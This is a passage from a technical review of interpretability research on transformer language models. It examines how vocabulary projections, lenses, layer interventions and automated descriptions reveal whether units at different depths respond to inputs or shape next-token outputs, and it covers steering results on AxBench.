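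However, the tuned lens could make early units look too output-tuned. Its training rewards any pattern that helps predict the final output, so it could learn to translate "contact" into "lenses" at a layer where the model represents only "contact". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a related problem. On prompts that require unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of those steps.

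Belrose and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information their tuned lens picks up. When they removed the directions that most affected the lens, the model's output also tended to change disproportionately. This makes it less likely that the lens relies on irrelevant correlations, but it doesn't show that a direction already represents the predicted word.

A learned correction also doesn't always help. *LatentLens* (2026) tried the tuned lens on the vectors that language models process for images. The tuned lens made at most 1.8 percentage points more of them interpretable than the logit lens did, and it did worse in three of the four model pairs. In one pair it helped in early layers, but the share of interpretable vectors fell by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. Vectors from images may behave differently from those for text, so this is only weak evidence about the units discussed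 here.

Arad and colleagues answer the concern about early layers by pointing out that many latents have high input scores even in layers 0 and 1, so their projected tokens must be coherent. This is a good reply to the claim that early projections are meaningless, because it is practically impossible for a list of 20 tokens to match most of a latent's triggers by chance. Gemma 2's vocabulary is so large that a randomly chosen token would be in such a list less than once in 10,000 tries.

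But the reply covers only the input half of the profile. A match with the triggers shows that the projection can recover the current word in a model with tied embeddings, but not that it could recover a prediction if an early latent made one. The reply also describes these latents as promoting the tokens on their lists, while their near-zero output scores suggest they don't make those tokens likely. It doesn't cover latents with low scores on both measures.

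Avrahamy and colleagues treat the two kinds of model differently for this reason. In their main experiments they project neurons from layers 4 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B, but only from layers 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. They also ran a wider test on read directions, which they split into components using the unembedding matrix. A component passed if texts written to match its description activated the neuron more than other texts did:

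| Layer | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 46% | 50% |
| 8 | 45% | 49% |
| 18 | 46% | 71% |

Random components passed about 20% to 25% of the time. The projection therefore seems to retain some information even in Llama's early layers, though it works better later. But the descriptions also drew on texts that activated the components, so the early results may depend little on the projected tokens.

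### Distance from the output

The logit lens leaves out everything that later layers add to the stream, as Belrose and colleagues show by writing its scores beside the model's:

model's scores = unembedding × normalise(stream + all later additions)

logit-lens scores = unembedding × normalise(stream)

A vocabulary projection leaves out a unit's indirect effects, which act through later layers. A unit in the last layer has no such effects, while a unit in layer 2 of a 26-layer model can act through more than 20 later layers.

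A simple calculation shows how this could produce a trend. Suppose every unit has the same direct effects on the tokens' scores, whatever its depth. Each later layer responds with a random effect that has a tenth of the variance of the direct one. With n layers remaining, the correlation between a unit's projection and its total effect is

correlation = 1 / √(1 + 0.1n)

The correlation is 0.91 with two layers remaining and 0.54 with 24 remaining. A measure of agreement between projection and effect would therefore rise with depth, even though the units write the same kind of vector at every depth.

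The pattern partly reflects a real difference between early and late units. Late units have fewer ways to affect the output indirectly, so their direct effects matter more. The bias comes from using the projection to choose which effects to look for, which is probably why the output score missed the "primary" latent's effect on "school".

A fairer test would choose the tokens by amplifying the unit and measuring what the model does. Liu and colleagues' interventions came closer to this, and their descriptions covered the effects of layer 0 latents almost as well as those of layer 24 latents. Distance may therefore explain part of the near-zero early output scores, as may other differences between the two studies.

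An early latent isn't output-tuned just because its effect can be described. If a latent detects "primary" and the model then predicts "school", it is still simpler to describe the latent by its trigger.

### What a list of 20 tokens misses

The output score depends on one listed token, so it is poorly suited to latents with small effects on many tokens. Suppose a latent raises the logits of 2,000 French tokens by 0.5 each. If their combined probability was 20%, it rises to about 29%, a substantial shift towards French. But if the best-placed listed token had a probability of 0.1%, its probability rises to only about 0.15%, so the latent's output score is about 0.0005.

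Many topic units could have effects like this. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America, and others that respond to medical abstracts or to any text that isn't in English. A neuron for medical text might make thousands of words slightly more likely, and the top 20 would be a small and perhaps unrepresentative sample of them.

The output score can also miss suppression, because it uses only the tokens at the top of the projection and suppressed tokens are at the bottom. A latent that strongly suppresses year tokens could get a score of zero. Since suppression neurons are most common in the final layers, the score may underestimate how many units there act on particular tokens. Skew and kurtosis do capture suppression, but they miss entropy neurons.

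Grammar is hard to express as a list of tokens, even when the model clearly uses it. In *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage that required an adjective next and correctly supplied "unacceptable", but no word for "adjective" appeared among the top tokens while it read. Such words did appear for the same passage when the question was about the part of speech.

The paper also split the model's vector for each concept, such as an animal or a country, into a part made of 16 token directions and a remainder. The token part contained only about 6% to 7% of the variance. But when the model had to name an item it had chosen, swapping the token parts of two concepts put the new concept in the top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%.

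Token directions capture much of what determines the word the model outputs, but little of the rest of the representation, which can matter for other tasks. Removing the strongest token directions from a range of middle layers hardly affected sentiment classification or grammar judgements, but it reduced accuracy on multi-step reasoning to nearly zero. If many middle-layer units support tasks like sentiment classification, both of Arad and colleagues' scores could be low for them even if their roles are clear.

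### Results from other methods

The Jacobian lens averages how a small change to the stream affects the final stream. It addresses two of these problems by correcting for changing coordinates and including the later layers' average response. The lens isn't fully independent, because it still ends with the unembedding matrix and gives one score per token.

In the last several layers of the Claude models, the Jacobian lens agrees closely with the logit lens. The Jacobian lens's agreement with the model's next token is near zero in most early layers, rises slowly through the middle and jumps in the last few layers. The late shift towards the next token therefore still appears after the Jacobian lens's correction. Before the last layers, the two lenses diverge, and the Jacobian lens produces readable words at depths where the logit lens doesn't. Low output scores in the middle layers are therefore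 weak evidence that the model isn't representing words it could output.

The result for the first third of the model is harder to interpret. The lens's directions for different tokens occupy only a small part of the available space in these layers, so the lens may be unable to distinguish between them. The lens also averages over contexts, which can hide a direction's effect. If a direction raises a token's score by 2 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 2 in the others, the average is zero even though the direction affects the score in every context.

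The lens does produce readable output at some layers in this range. In the experiment with blended country names, the names began to appear after a few layers when the input was almost entirely one country. Ambiguous blends became readable only around 38% of the model's depth.

Avrahamy and colleagues used the model to decode write directions. They gave it examples of copying, such as "cat → cat", followed by a neuron's output weights, and counted the words it produced. Removing one component of the weights made the words on that component's list 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different component made them 14% to 24% more frequent. This worked in layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B as well as in later layers of both models, so the model can recover the projected words even in that early layer. Copying a word shows what a vector represents, but it doesn't show whether the neuron makes that word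 likely to come next.

Interventions on whole layers don't rely on token lists. The experiment with the months task used one, and it supports the general order from input to prediction, but not for individual units.

### Which parts of the profile hold up

The checks cover different parts of the profile, and none covers all of it:

| Check | Problem it addresses | Part of the profile it supports or questions |
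| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons in five Pythia models | Tied embeddings | Supports the late rise in prediction and suppression neurons |
| Latents in Llama-3.1-8B | Tied embeddings | Supports early triggers and late promoted tokens, but questions high early input scores |
| Jacobian lens | Coordinates and distance | Supports the late shift to the next token, but questions the low scores in the middle |
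| Liu and colleagues' interventions | Distance | Questions the near-zero early output scores |
| Neuron activation tests in GPT-2 | All four, because they don't use projection | Supports early single-token triggers |

The late rise in output-tuned units has the best support, since it appears in both neurons and latents, and in models with tied and separate embeddings. The early triggers are also secure, because Gurnee and colleagues found single-token neurons from their activations alone. The near-zero early output scores and the low scores in the middle are much less certain. A useful test would be to multiply each latent's write direction by the Jacobian matrix before projecting it, and recalculate both scores in a model with separate embeddings.

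## Stages of inference and why the change comes with depth

The rise in output-tuned units in later layers appears in several model families and remains after the checks on vocabulary projection. One explanation is that a model's layers fall into stages with different jobs. A rival explanation is that all the layers do much the same job, each moving the residual stream a little closer to the final prediction. A simpler argument is that the architecture makes a unit's possible effects depend on how many layers come after it.

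### The four stages

Lad and colleagues propose that a transformer works through four stages. They later extended their study to 16 models by adding the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families to GPT-2, Pythia and Phi.

| Stage | What the layers do | Expected signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens, severe damage if a layer is missing |
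| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Probes improve, but the next-token prediction hardly does |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons appear, the prediction narrows |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that add noise to the prediction | Suppression neurons appear, feed-forward outputs grow |

Most input-tuned units would belong to the first stage and most output-tuned units to the last two. Units that fit neither description well would belong to the second stage.

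The first hint of separate stages came from comparing whole layers. Lad and colleagues used centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, the layers fell into blocks, with high similarity inside each block. Representations therefore change unevenly with depth, but we can't tell from similarity alone what each block does.

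### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues then intervened on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. They either deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, and compared the result with the intact model.

When a layer was deleted or swapped, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, without retraining. That range evidently excludes the first layer, which every model needed. Deleting or swapping it left the models uncertain among many tokens rather than repeating one token. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Scores on three standard benchmarks followed the same pattern.

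Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which the residual stream helps explain. If x is the stream before two layers that add f and g, then:

normal order = x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

swapped order = x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

first layer deleted = x + g(x)

If two neighbouring layers each respond in nearly the same way whether or not the other has already run, swapping them barely changes the result. Deleting one removes its contribution completely. The small effect of swaps therefore suggests that neighbouring middle layers depend little on each other's latest output, though each may still contribute to the result.

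The damage from deleting the first layer is harder to interpret. Every later layer was trained on a residual stream that contains the first layer's output, so deleting that layer gives the later ones input unlike anything in training. Deletion also removes whatever the layer adds to every token alike. The experiment therefore shows that later layers rely on the first one, but we need other evidence to show that early layers join tokens into words.

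Some of that evidence comes from attention to the previous five tokens, which peaks early. It then declines gradually with depth instead of dropping at a boundary. Nearby tokens are useful for grammar as well as for joining word fragments, so the measure can't separate the two. The split-word experiments described earlier are much stronger evidence of fragment joining.

Lad and colleagues found large feed-forward outputs in the final layers of all 16 models, and they take this as a sign that these layers contribute more to the stream. However, a longer output can turn the stream less, because the stream also tends to grow. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to a stream of length 20 turns the stream by about 27 degrees, while adding a vector of length 30 at right angles to a stream of length 100 turns it by only about 17 degrees.

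### What the middle layers build

To test whether middle layers build features, Lad and colleagues used pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the word's vectors to tell whether the two sentences used it in the same sense. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell.

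The logit-lens predictions get hardly any closer to the final one in the first half of the network, and they stay very uncertain until around the midpoint. The middle layers therefore seem to hold information about meaning that the model has not yet turned into a next-token prediction.

This would explain why dictionary latents in the middle layers score low on both of Arad and colleagues' measures. Suppose a latent marks "bank" as the side of a river. This helps the model predict "erosion" in one sentence and process a verb ten words later in another. The latent doesn't promote any particular next token, so its output score is low. Later layers use its write direction, which needn't resemble the unembedding vector for "bank", so its input score can be low too.

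The evidence for this account is moderate. In the five models whose results Lad and colleagues plot together, the probes stay below 65% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. The uncertain predictions come from the logit lens, which misses words that the Jacobian lens finds at the same depths.

### Testing the last stage by repeating layers

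If the last layers sharpen the prediction, running them twice should sharpen it further. Lad and colleagues repeated each layer in a block of five, so the order became, for example, 20, 20, 21, 21. Repeating blocks in the second half of the model lowered the uncertainty of the final prediction more than repeating earlier blocks did. Repeating layers at about 80% to 90% of the model's depth also improved benchmark performance.

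The experiment is useful evidence because it is an intervention and doesn't depend on classifying neurons. But each repeated block contains attention heads and several kinds of neuron, so the result doesn't show that suppression neurons cause the sharpening. Doubling only the outputs of those neurons would be a more direct test.

Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer can take part in several stages. Their curves are also averages, and individual tokens may take different paths through the network. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) call the stages a hypothesis in the abstract of the conference version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, but an earlier version called them a framework. "Hypothesis" is the better word, since most of the evidence shows only that certain measurements change at similar depths.

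### Enrichment and depletion neurons

The relation between what a neuron reads and what it writes, which Gerstner and Schütze found to change with depth, is another sign that layers do different jobs. They measure it with the cosine between the read direction r and the write direction w:

cosine = (r · w) / (length of r × length of w)

The cosine between r and w is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The first toy neuron, with r = (2, 0, −1) and w = (0, 1, −0.5), has a cosine of 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. The second toy neuron, which cancelled what the first one wrote, has a cosine of −1.

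All 12 models in the study have gated feed-forward layers, so each neuron has a second read direction, the gate vector g. Leaving out normalisation, its activation is

a = Swish(g · x) × (r · x)

where Swish leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings negative values close to zero. The gate mostly controls how strongly the neuron responds, and r controls the sign.

For example, suppose r has length 1, the stream contains an amount 2 of it, and the gate's value is 0.5. The activation is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If w equals r, the neuron adds 1 and the amount rises to 3. If w is the opposite of r, the amount drops to 1. If the amount starts at −2 instead, it becomes −3 in the first case and −1 in the second. A positive cosine between r and w therefore amplifies the amount of r in the stream, and a negative cosine shrinks it. Gerstner and Schütze call the two kinds of neuron enrichment and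 depletion neurons.

The median cosine is positive in the early layers and negative at the end in all 12 models, which come from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama-3.2-3B, which is typical, about a quarter of neurons have a write direction with a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value to one of their read directions. The share reaches half in layers 7 to 11 of 28. More than 80% of these neurons are "conditional enrichment" neurons, which amplify r when an unrelated gate direction is also present.

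These cosines are too large to be due to chance, since two random directions in this model's 3,072-dimensional stream would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But the values are rarely close to 1, so most of these neurons add something related to what they detect instead of an exact copy. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron that might detect "Ireland" and write "Dublin".

They hypothesize that enrichment neurons carry out feature engineering and depletion neurons carry out residual sharpening. The cosines come from the weights alone, and experiments to remove each kind of neuron and measure the damage had been planned but not yet run.

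The second link is difficult because depletion isn't the same as suppressing tokens. In OLMo-7B, neuron 29.10900 is a conditional depletion neuron, but it promotes the word "these". It responds when the stream contains both a direction opposed to "these" and predictions such as "nowadays", and it shrinks the opposed direction. This makes sense in contexts where "these days" could follow. Counting depletion neurons therefore doesn't tell us how many suppression neurons there are.

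The pattern is also different in older models, since the depletion-like neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2, and Voita and colleagues in OPT, are mostly in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze attribute the difference to gated activation functions, which GPT-2 and OPT lack. That is plausible, though newer models differ from those two in many other ways, including training data.

Prediction neurons nevertheless become common in the second half of both GPT-2 and newer models, so the change from input-tuned to output-tuned units doesn't seem to require early enrichment and late depletion.

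### What the architecture requires

A unit can affect only the layers above it, at its own position in the text and at later ones. The number of places that can read its output therefore shrinks with depth. Take a 24-layer model and a position with ten more tokens after it:

| Layer of the neuron | Later layers | Positions that can use its output | Combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 22 | 11 | 242 |
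| 12 | 12 | 11 | 132 |
| 23 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 24 | 0 | None, except through the scores at its own position | 0 |

A neuron in the last layer can help the model only by changing the next-token scores at its own position, so training adjusts its weights only through that effect. An early neuron can also help in other ways, for example by marking a word as a surname, which an attention head thirty tokens later might use.

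The information available to a unit, by contrast, grows with depth. The first attention heads can read only embeddings, so the first layers have little information beyond individual tokens and their neighbours. A neuron that predicts "Austin" after a question about Texas needs the results of earlier steps. Because of these two constraints, early units are better placed to describe the input and late units to determine the output.

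This argument requires very little evidence, but it explains less than the stages of inference are meant to. It strictly constrains only the last layer. A neuron in layer 5 could still promote "rag" after "st", since that prediction needs only the current token. The argument also doesn't explain why prediction neurons become common at the midpoint instead of at a quarter or three quarters of the depth.

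It also doesn't imply that late neurons should have sharp effects on small groups of tokens. A last-layer neuron could slightly shift the scores of thousands of tokens, or change the model's certainty as entropy neurons do. Something about language or training must explain why some neurons promote only years or only words ending in "-ing".

### Models that repeat their layers

Looped language models, which run the same block of layers several times, can be used to test the architectural argument. Many also have a few layers before the block (the prelude) and a few after it (the coda) that run only once. In a model with a coda, no repeated layer is the last one. If the argument is right, neurons that serve only the next-token scores should be in the coda.

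Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) mostly found this in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. In the looped models they checked, prediction and suppression neurons tend to be in the coda. The exception is Ouro, which has no prelude or coda and has these neurons inside its repeated block.

Ouro is still consistent with the argument. The 1.4-billion-parameter version runs the same 24 layers four times. The last of these layers is followed by 72 more layer steps on the first pass and none on the fourth. The same weights therefore have to support further processing in the first three passes and produce the answer in the fourth.

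The early layers of the next pass appear to undo some of what the previous pass did. When Blayney and colleagues applied the logit lens to multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy in Ouro's later loops started high, fell in the first layers of the block and rose again towards the end. They conclude that the first layers convert the stream back out of a form suited to predicting tokens. Ouro therefore has readable predictions after a quarter of its total computation, although they come at the end of a loop.

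The coda result is weaker than it looks for "retrofitted" looped models, which start from an ordinary pretrained model. Their coda handles the final stages of the original model, so its prediction neurons may predate the loop. Looped models trained from scratch are the better test. Blayney and colleagues also counted the neurons from the weights and treated the result as secondary, so how much the coda's neurons affect the predictions is unknown.

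Their main finding concerns attention. They calculate a mixing score, which is the entropy of a head's attention weights divided by the largest entropy possible at that position. If a head can attend to four tokens and divides its attention equally between two, the entropy is 1 bit out of a possible 2, so the score is 0.5. For each loop, they then compared how the score changes with depth in the looped model and in a comparable ordinary one:

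| Model | Average correlation with an ordinary model |
| --- | --- |
| Retrofitted Llama | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0.47 |
| Huginn-0125 | −0.24 |

The first two models repeat something very like the usual sequence, and Ouro repeats it moderately well. The sequence also appeared in small looped models trained from scratch with a loss only on the final output, so it didn't depend on training each loop to produce an answer. Blayney and colleagues advise caution about these small models.

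Huginn works without the usual sequence of attention patterns, so a language model doesn't need that sequence. Blayney and colleagues attribute its absence to Huginn's repeated normalisation of the residual stream, which prevents a few very large activations from forming. When they removed the source of such activations from the retrofitted Llama, its usual sequence disappeared too. The attention stages may therefore depend on a particular aspect of how most transformers process the stream. The experiment didn't test whether prediction neurons also depend on it.

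### Whether latents persist or are replaced

The stages could consist of different units, or of the same units whose effects change as they get closer to the output. Dictionaries for neighbouring layers are trained separately, so a latent in one layer has no labelled counterpart in the next. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, look for counterparts by comparing write directions. For each residual-stream latent in Gemma-2-2B, they find the most similar latent in three places:

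- the residual stream one layer earlier
- the current layer's feed-forward output
- the current layer's attention output

They then check which of these matches are active at the same time as the current latent. If only the earlier residual latent is active, the current one was probably carried forward. If only the feed-forward latent is active, the layer probably created it.

In these results, the 26 layers fall roughly into three ranges. In layers 0 to 5, the origin of many latents is unclear. Layers 6 to 15 are fairly stable. From layer 16, more and more latents come from the previous layer's stream. Latents that seem to come from the feed-forward network peak slightly around layer 18 and then become rarer, so fewer new latents appear near the end.

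Laptev and colleagues tested the matching by removing a latent's closest match from the model's activations and checking whether the latent itself switched off. It did so much more often than when they removed a random choice from the five closest matches. At least some matched latents are therefore causally connected, as well as similar in direction.

Some persistence is unavoidable because each layer only adds to the stream it receives, but small changes can accumulate. If a latent's direction has a cosine of 0.95 with its match in the next layer, and each change is independent of the others, the cosine after 20 layers is about 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. The first and last directions would then have little in common, even though every neighbouring pair would look nearly identical. Laptev and colleagues link latents one layer at a time because meanings change too much for direct comparison across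 many layers.

These results are directly relevant to the profile of input and output scores, because Arad and colleagues used dictionaries of the same size from the same collection. In the last third of Gemma-2-2B, their output scores are highest and fewer new latents appear. Many late output-tuned latents could therefore be continuations of latents from around layer 18. A continued latent keeps roughly the same write direction, so it promotes roughly the same tokens. If its output score rises from one layer to the next, this is probably because fewer layers remain to change its effect.

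The large difference between early and late layers probably involves different latents. For instance, the "primary" latent in layer 8 and the "hair" latent in layer 22 promote unrelated words. Calculating both scores along each chain of matched latents would show how much of the profile comes from latents being replaced and how much from latents that persist.

### Stages or gradual refinement

The iterative inference hypothesis, the rival to the stage account, holds that each layer slightly improves the model's current guess about the next token. On this view, layers overlap in what they do, and later ones can repair earlier mistakes. The hypothesis easily explains why removing or swapping a middle layer can do little harm.

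Lad and colleagues found support for both views when they swapped layers in Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL. They moved a feed-forward network one place earlier and compared its output with its usual output and with that of the network it had displaced. Across the region they assign to feature engineering, the moved network's output was more like the displaced network's than its own usual output. Neighbouring networks there seem to do overlapping work.

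From about halfway through the models, a moved feed-forward network's output stayed close to its own usual output and became almost unrelated to its neighbours'. So the feed-forward networks seem interchangeable in much of the first half and specialised in the second. Attention heads became more redundant in the second half of GPT-2 XL but not of Pythia.

If refinement begins at the first layer, early layers should already contain guesses about the next token. The tuned lens finds readable predictions in earlier layers than the logit lens does, but it may do some of the predicting itself, so these predictions aren't clear evidence of early guesses.

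The evidence of refinement is clearer near the end of the network. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B, 28.4737, that activates when the stream already represents "review" and then promotes "review" further. Such a neuron is output-tuned, but it responds to a prediction too, so a label based on the next token describes both its input and its output.

Looped models give mixed evidence for gradual refinement. In Huginn, a linear probe's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rises sharply over about the first ten loops and then levels off, which is consistent with refinement. But across the looped models Blayney and colleagues studied, later loops didn't make the next-token distribution meaningfully more certain. Extra processing can improve what the residual stream represents without making the prediction more certain, so "refinement" is ambiguous unless we specify what improves.

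Measurements of different kinds also put the changes at different depths:

| What changes | Models | Relative depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction neurons become common | 16 models in five families | About 50% |
| Changes aimed at the input stop mattering in a task about months | Three models | About 67% |
| Where dictionary latents come from | Gemma-2-2B | About 23% and 62% |
| What the Jacobian lens shows | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 38% and 92% |

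Some spread is expected because the models differ, but it still makes four stages with fixed boundaries hard to defend. The results better fit a gradual change in the mix of work across layers, with a marked shift somewhere after the first third and another near the output.

Averaging over tokens makes it harder to tell whether predictions form suddenly or gradually. Suppose each prediction forms in a single layer, and those layers are spread evenly between 50% and 100% of the depth. The average distance to the final prediction would then fall in a straight line over the second half, just as it would if every prediction improved a little at each layer. Curves for individual tokens would distinguish the two cases.

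## Which description works at which depth

If the mix of units changes with depth, the most useful way to describe them may change too. Researchers can check this by describing a unit twice, once from the texts that trigger it and once from its effects, then testing both descriptions on the model. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) did this for latents and neurons from every layer of four models in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

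### Writing and testing the descriptions

They gave a language model, GPT-4o mini, one of three kinds of evidence about a unit and had it write a short description:

| Method | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| MaxAct | Texts that strongly activate the unit |
| VocabProj | The 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in its vocabulary projection |
| TokenChange | The tokens whose logits rise or fall most when the unit is amplified on 32 random passages |

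They also combined the methods, either by giving GPT-4o mini all the evidence at once or by joining the finished descriptions.

For the input test, a second model reads only the description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the unit's average peak activation is higher on the first five. For the output test, the experimenters steer with the unit while the model continues neutral openings such as "I think", and do the same with two random units. A judge model then picks which of the three sets of texts fits the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

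The input test has no fixed baseline. If a description of a latent is wrong, the latent will probably stay at zero on all ten sentences, and a tie counts as a failure, so a bad description can score close to 0%. Neurons in newer models are rarely at exactly zero, so a bad description of a neuron would pass about half the time. The 71% that VocabProj scored for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct is therefore only about 20 points above what a bad description would score.

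### Results on average and by layer

These are the pass rates for three sets of dictionaries, averaged over layers, with margins of error of about 1 to 3 points. The last column is for GPT-4o mini given all the evidence at once.

| Dictionary latents | Test | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, feed-forward | Input | 56% | 20% | 25% | 63% |
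| | Output | 50% | 48% | 53% | 52% |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | Input | 44% | 24% | 25% | 60% |
| | Output | 44% | 43% | 43% | 47% |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward | Input | 40% | 6% | 6% | 50% |
| | Output | 34% | 38% | 37% | 37% |

MaxAct does far better than the other single methods on the input test. On the output test, the differences are mostly within the margins of error, so these results don't support Gur-Arieh and colleagues' general conclusion that effect-based descriptions do best on this test across all models and types of unit. The advantage of effect-based descriptions is clearer in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, where VocabProj scored 56.5% and MaxAct 49.2%.

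Surprisingly, combining the evidence helps most on the input test, although the added evidence concerns outputs. One reason may be that a longer description gives the second model more words to try, and a single activating word is enough to pass. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest a similar reason why raw evidence does better on the input test and joined descriptions do better on the output test.

The main reported change with depth is that VocabProj does worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improves in later ones. Part of this trend probably comes from the projection's bias against units far from the output.

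The earlier results from *SAEExplainer* and from Geva and colleagues showed no matching decline for trigger-based descriptions. So the best description of a unit depends on what it is meant to predict. Trigger texts are the best single source at any depth for predicting when a unit will activate. Projected tokens become more useful with depth for predicting what the unit does to the output.

Combined descriptions are the safest default, although averages over layers don't show that they are best at every depth. They can also capture a role that neither the input description nor the output description shows alone. For example, one latent activates on sentences about competition in business and promotes words about war, which together suggest that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

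Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma latents by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41 latents. For 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 VocabProj gave a broader concept, and for 13 they had no clear relation. All 100 latents had descriptions that passed both tests, so the share of unrelated pairs could be higher among latents in general.

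Effect-based descriptions are also useful when no known text activates a latent. In some Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, up to 29% of latents never activated on the text collected for them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled such latents and built prompts from the projected and changed tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled latents in the residual stream but only 9% in the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts that used these tokens consisted of a start marker and one token. A comparison with random tokens would show how much the descriptions helped.

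Describing a neuron in parts can also help. For neurons in layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, Avrahamy and colleagues split the read weights into components, described each component from its projected tokens and the texts that activated it most, and merged the descriptions. A judge model compared these merged descriptions with ones written for the whole neuron from the same two kinds of evidence. Both explained the strongest activations about equally well, but the merged descriptions explained moderate activations better. The comparison didn't test how well either kind describes the neuron's effects on the output.

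### Earlier tests of trigger-based descriptions

The usual method for describing units automatically comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues' *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 explain neurons in GPT-2 from texts that activated them, then scored each explanation by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. OpenAI released explanations of all 307,200 neurons, but many were poor. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* reports an average score in layer 10 of 0.147, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

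This score measures only the input side. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues) also tested whether the neurons had a causal role in representing the concepts named in their explanations. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal efficacy.

Paulo and colleagues found a related problem for dictionary latents in 2024. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that in that study, several trigger-based scores correlated negatively with an intervention-based score, though Arad and colleagues describe the correlation as weak. Depth could contribute to it, because if early latents have especially clear triggers and late ones especially clear effects, pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if no single layer had one.

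### Steering with latents chosen by output score

Steering is a practical test of these descriptions, because someone who wants text about hair needs a latent that actually produces it. Arad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 with each latent on 50 short openings, generated up to 20 tokens each time, and calculated:

generation success = appearances of the latent's 20 projected tokens / number of texts

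For example, if one text contains "hair" three times and another contains none of the listed tokens, generation success is 1.5. Very high values usually mean that the model is repeating itself, so they discarded steering strengths with a success above 3. They then chose the remaining strength with the best ratio of success to perplexity.

A latent's output score measures how much amplifying it raises the probability of a projected token. Removing latents with scores below 0.01, about 60% of the total, raised mean success by about 0.4. Removing the same number at random made no significant difference.

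They also tried the filter on later layers alone, which makes it possible to compare choosing by depth with choosing by score:

| Latents kept | Share kept | Mean generation success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 0.5–0.6 |
| Later layers only | About 40% | About 0.8 |
| Output score of at least 0.01, any layer | About 40% | About 0.9–1.0 |
| Highest output scores, any layer | Small | 1.1–1.4 |
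| Highest output scores, later layers only | Small | 1.1–1.4 |

"Later layers" means the last 10 of 26 in the 2B model and the last 18 of 42 in the 9B model, so the depth rule and the 0.01 threshold keep almost the same share of latents. The depth rule gives roughly half to three quarters of the threshold's gain. Restricting high-scoring latents to later layers gives no visible further gain, probably because few early latents score that high.

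This comparison favours the output score because the score and generation success use the same list of 20 tokens. A latent that produced good text about hair without any listed word could fail on both. A fairer test would judge the text itself.

### Results on AxBench

AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, judges the text directly. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the formula for the overall rating, which is a harmonic mean:

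rating = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall rating of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall rating zero. A latent that makes the model repeat "hair" therefore can't get a high overall rating.

Wu and colleagues found that latents steered poorly compared with simple alternatives. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and then removed latents with low output scores:

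| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The strictest filter multiplied the mean rating by 1.9 in layer 20 and by 1.2 in layer 31. Arad and colleagues report an improvement of two to three times because they compare their filtered results with AxBench's published figures of 0.191 and 0.140. Their unfiltered results were already 1.5 and 2.8 times those figures, which they suggest could be due to different instructions or an unstable judge. Most of the reported improvement in layer 31 therefore does not come from the filter.

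The 0.01 threshold that worked well in the first experiment helps much less here. It adds 0.067 in layer 31 and 0.045 in layer 20, where the looser threshold of 0.001 adds more.

Arad and colleagues also report that filtered latents in layer 20 reach 90.7% of the best method's performance. That figure is 0.546 divided by 0.602, the result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights. LoRA isn't the best method in their table under any reading:

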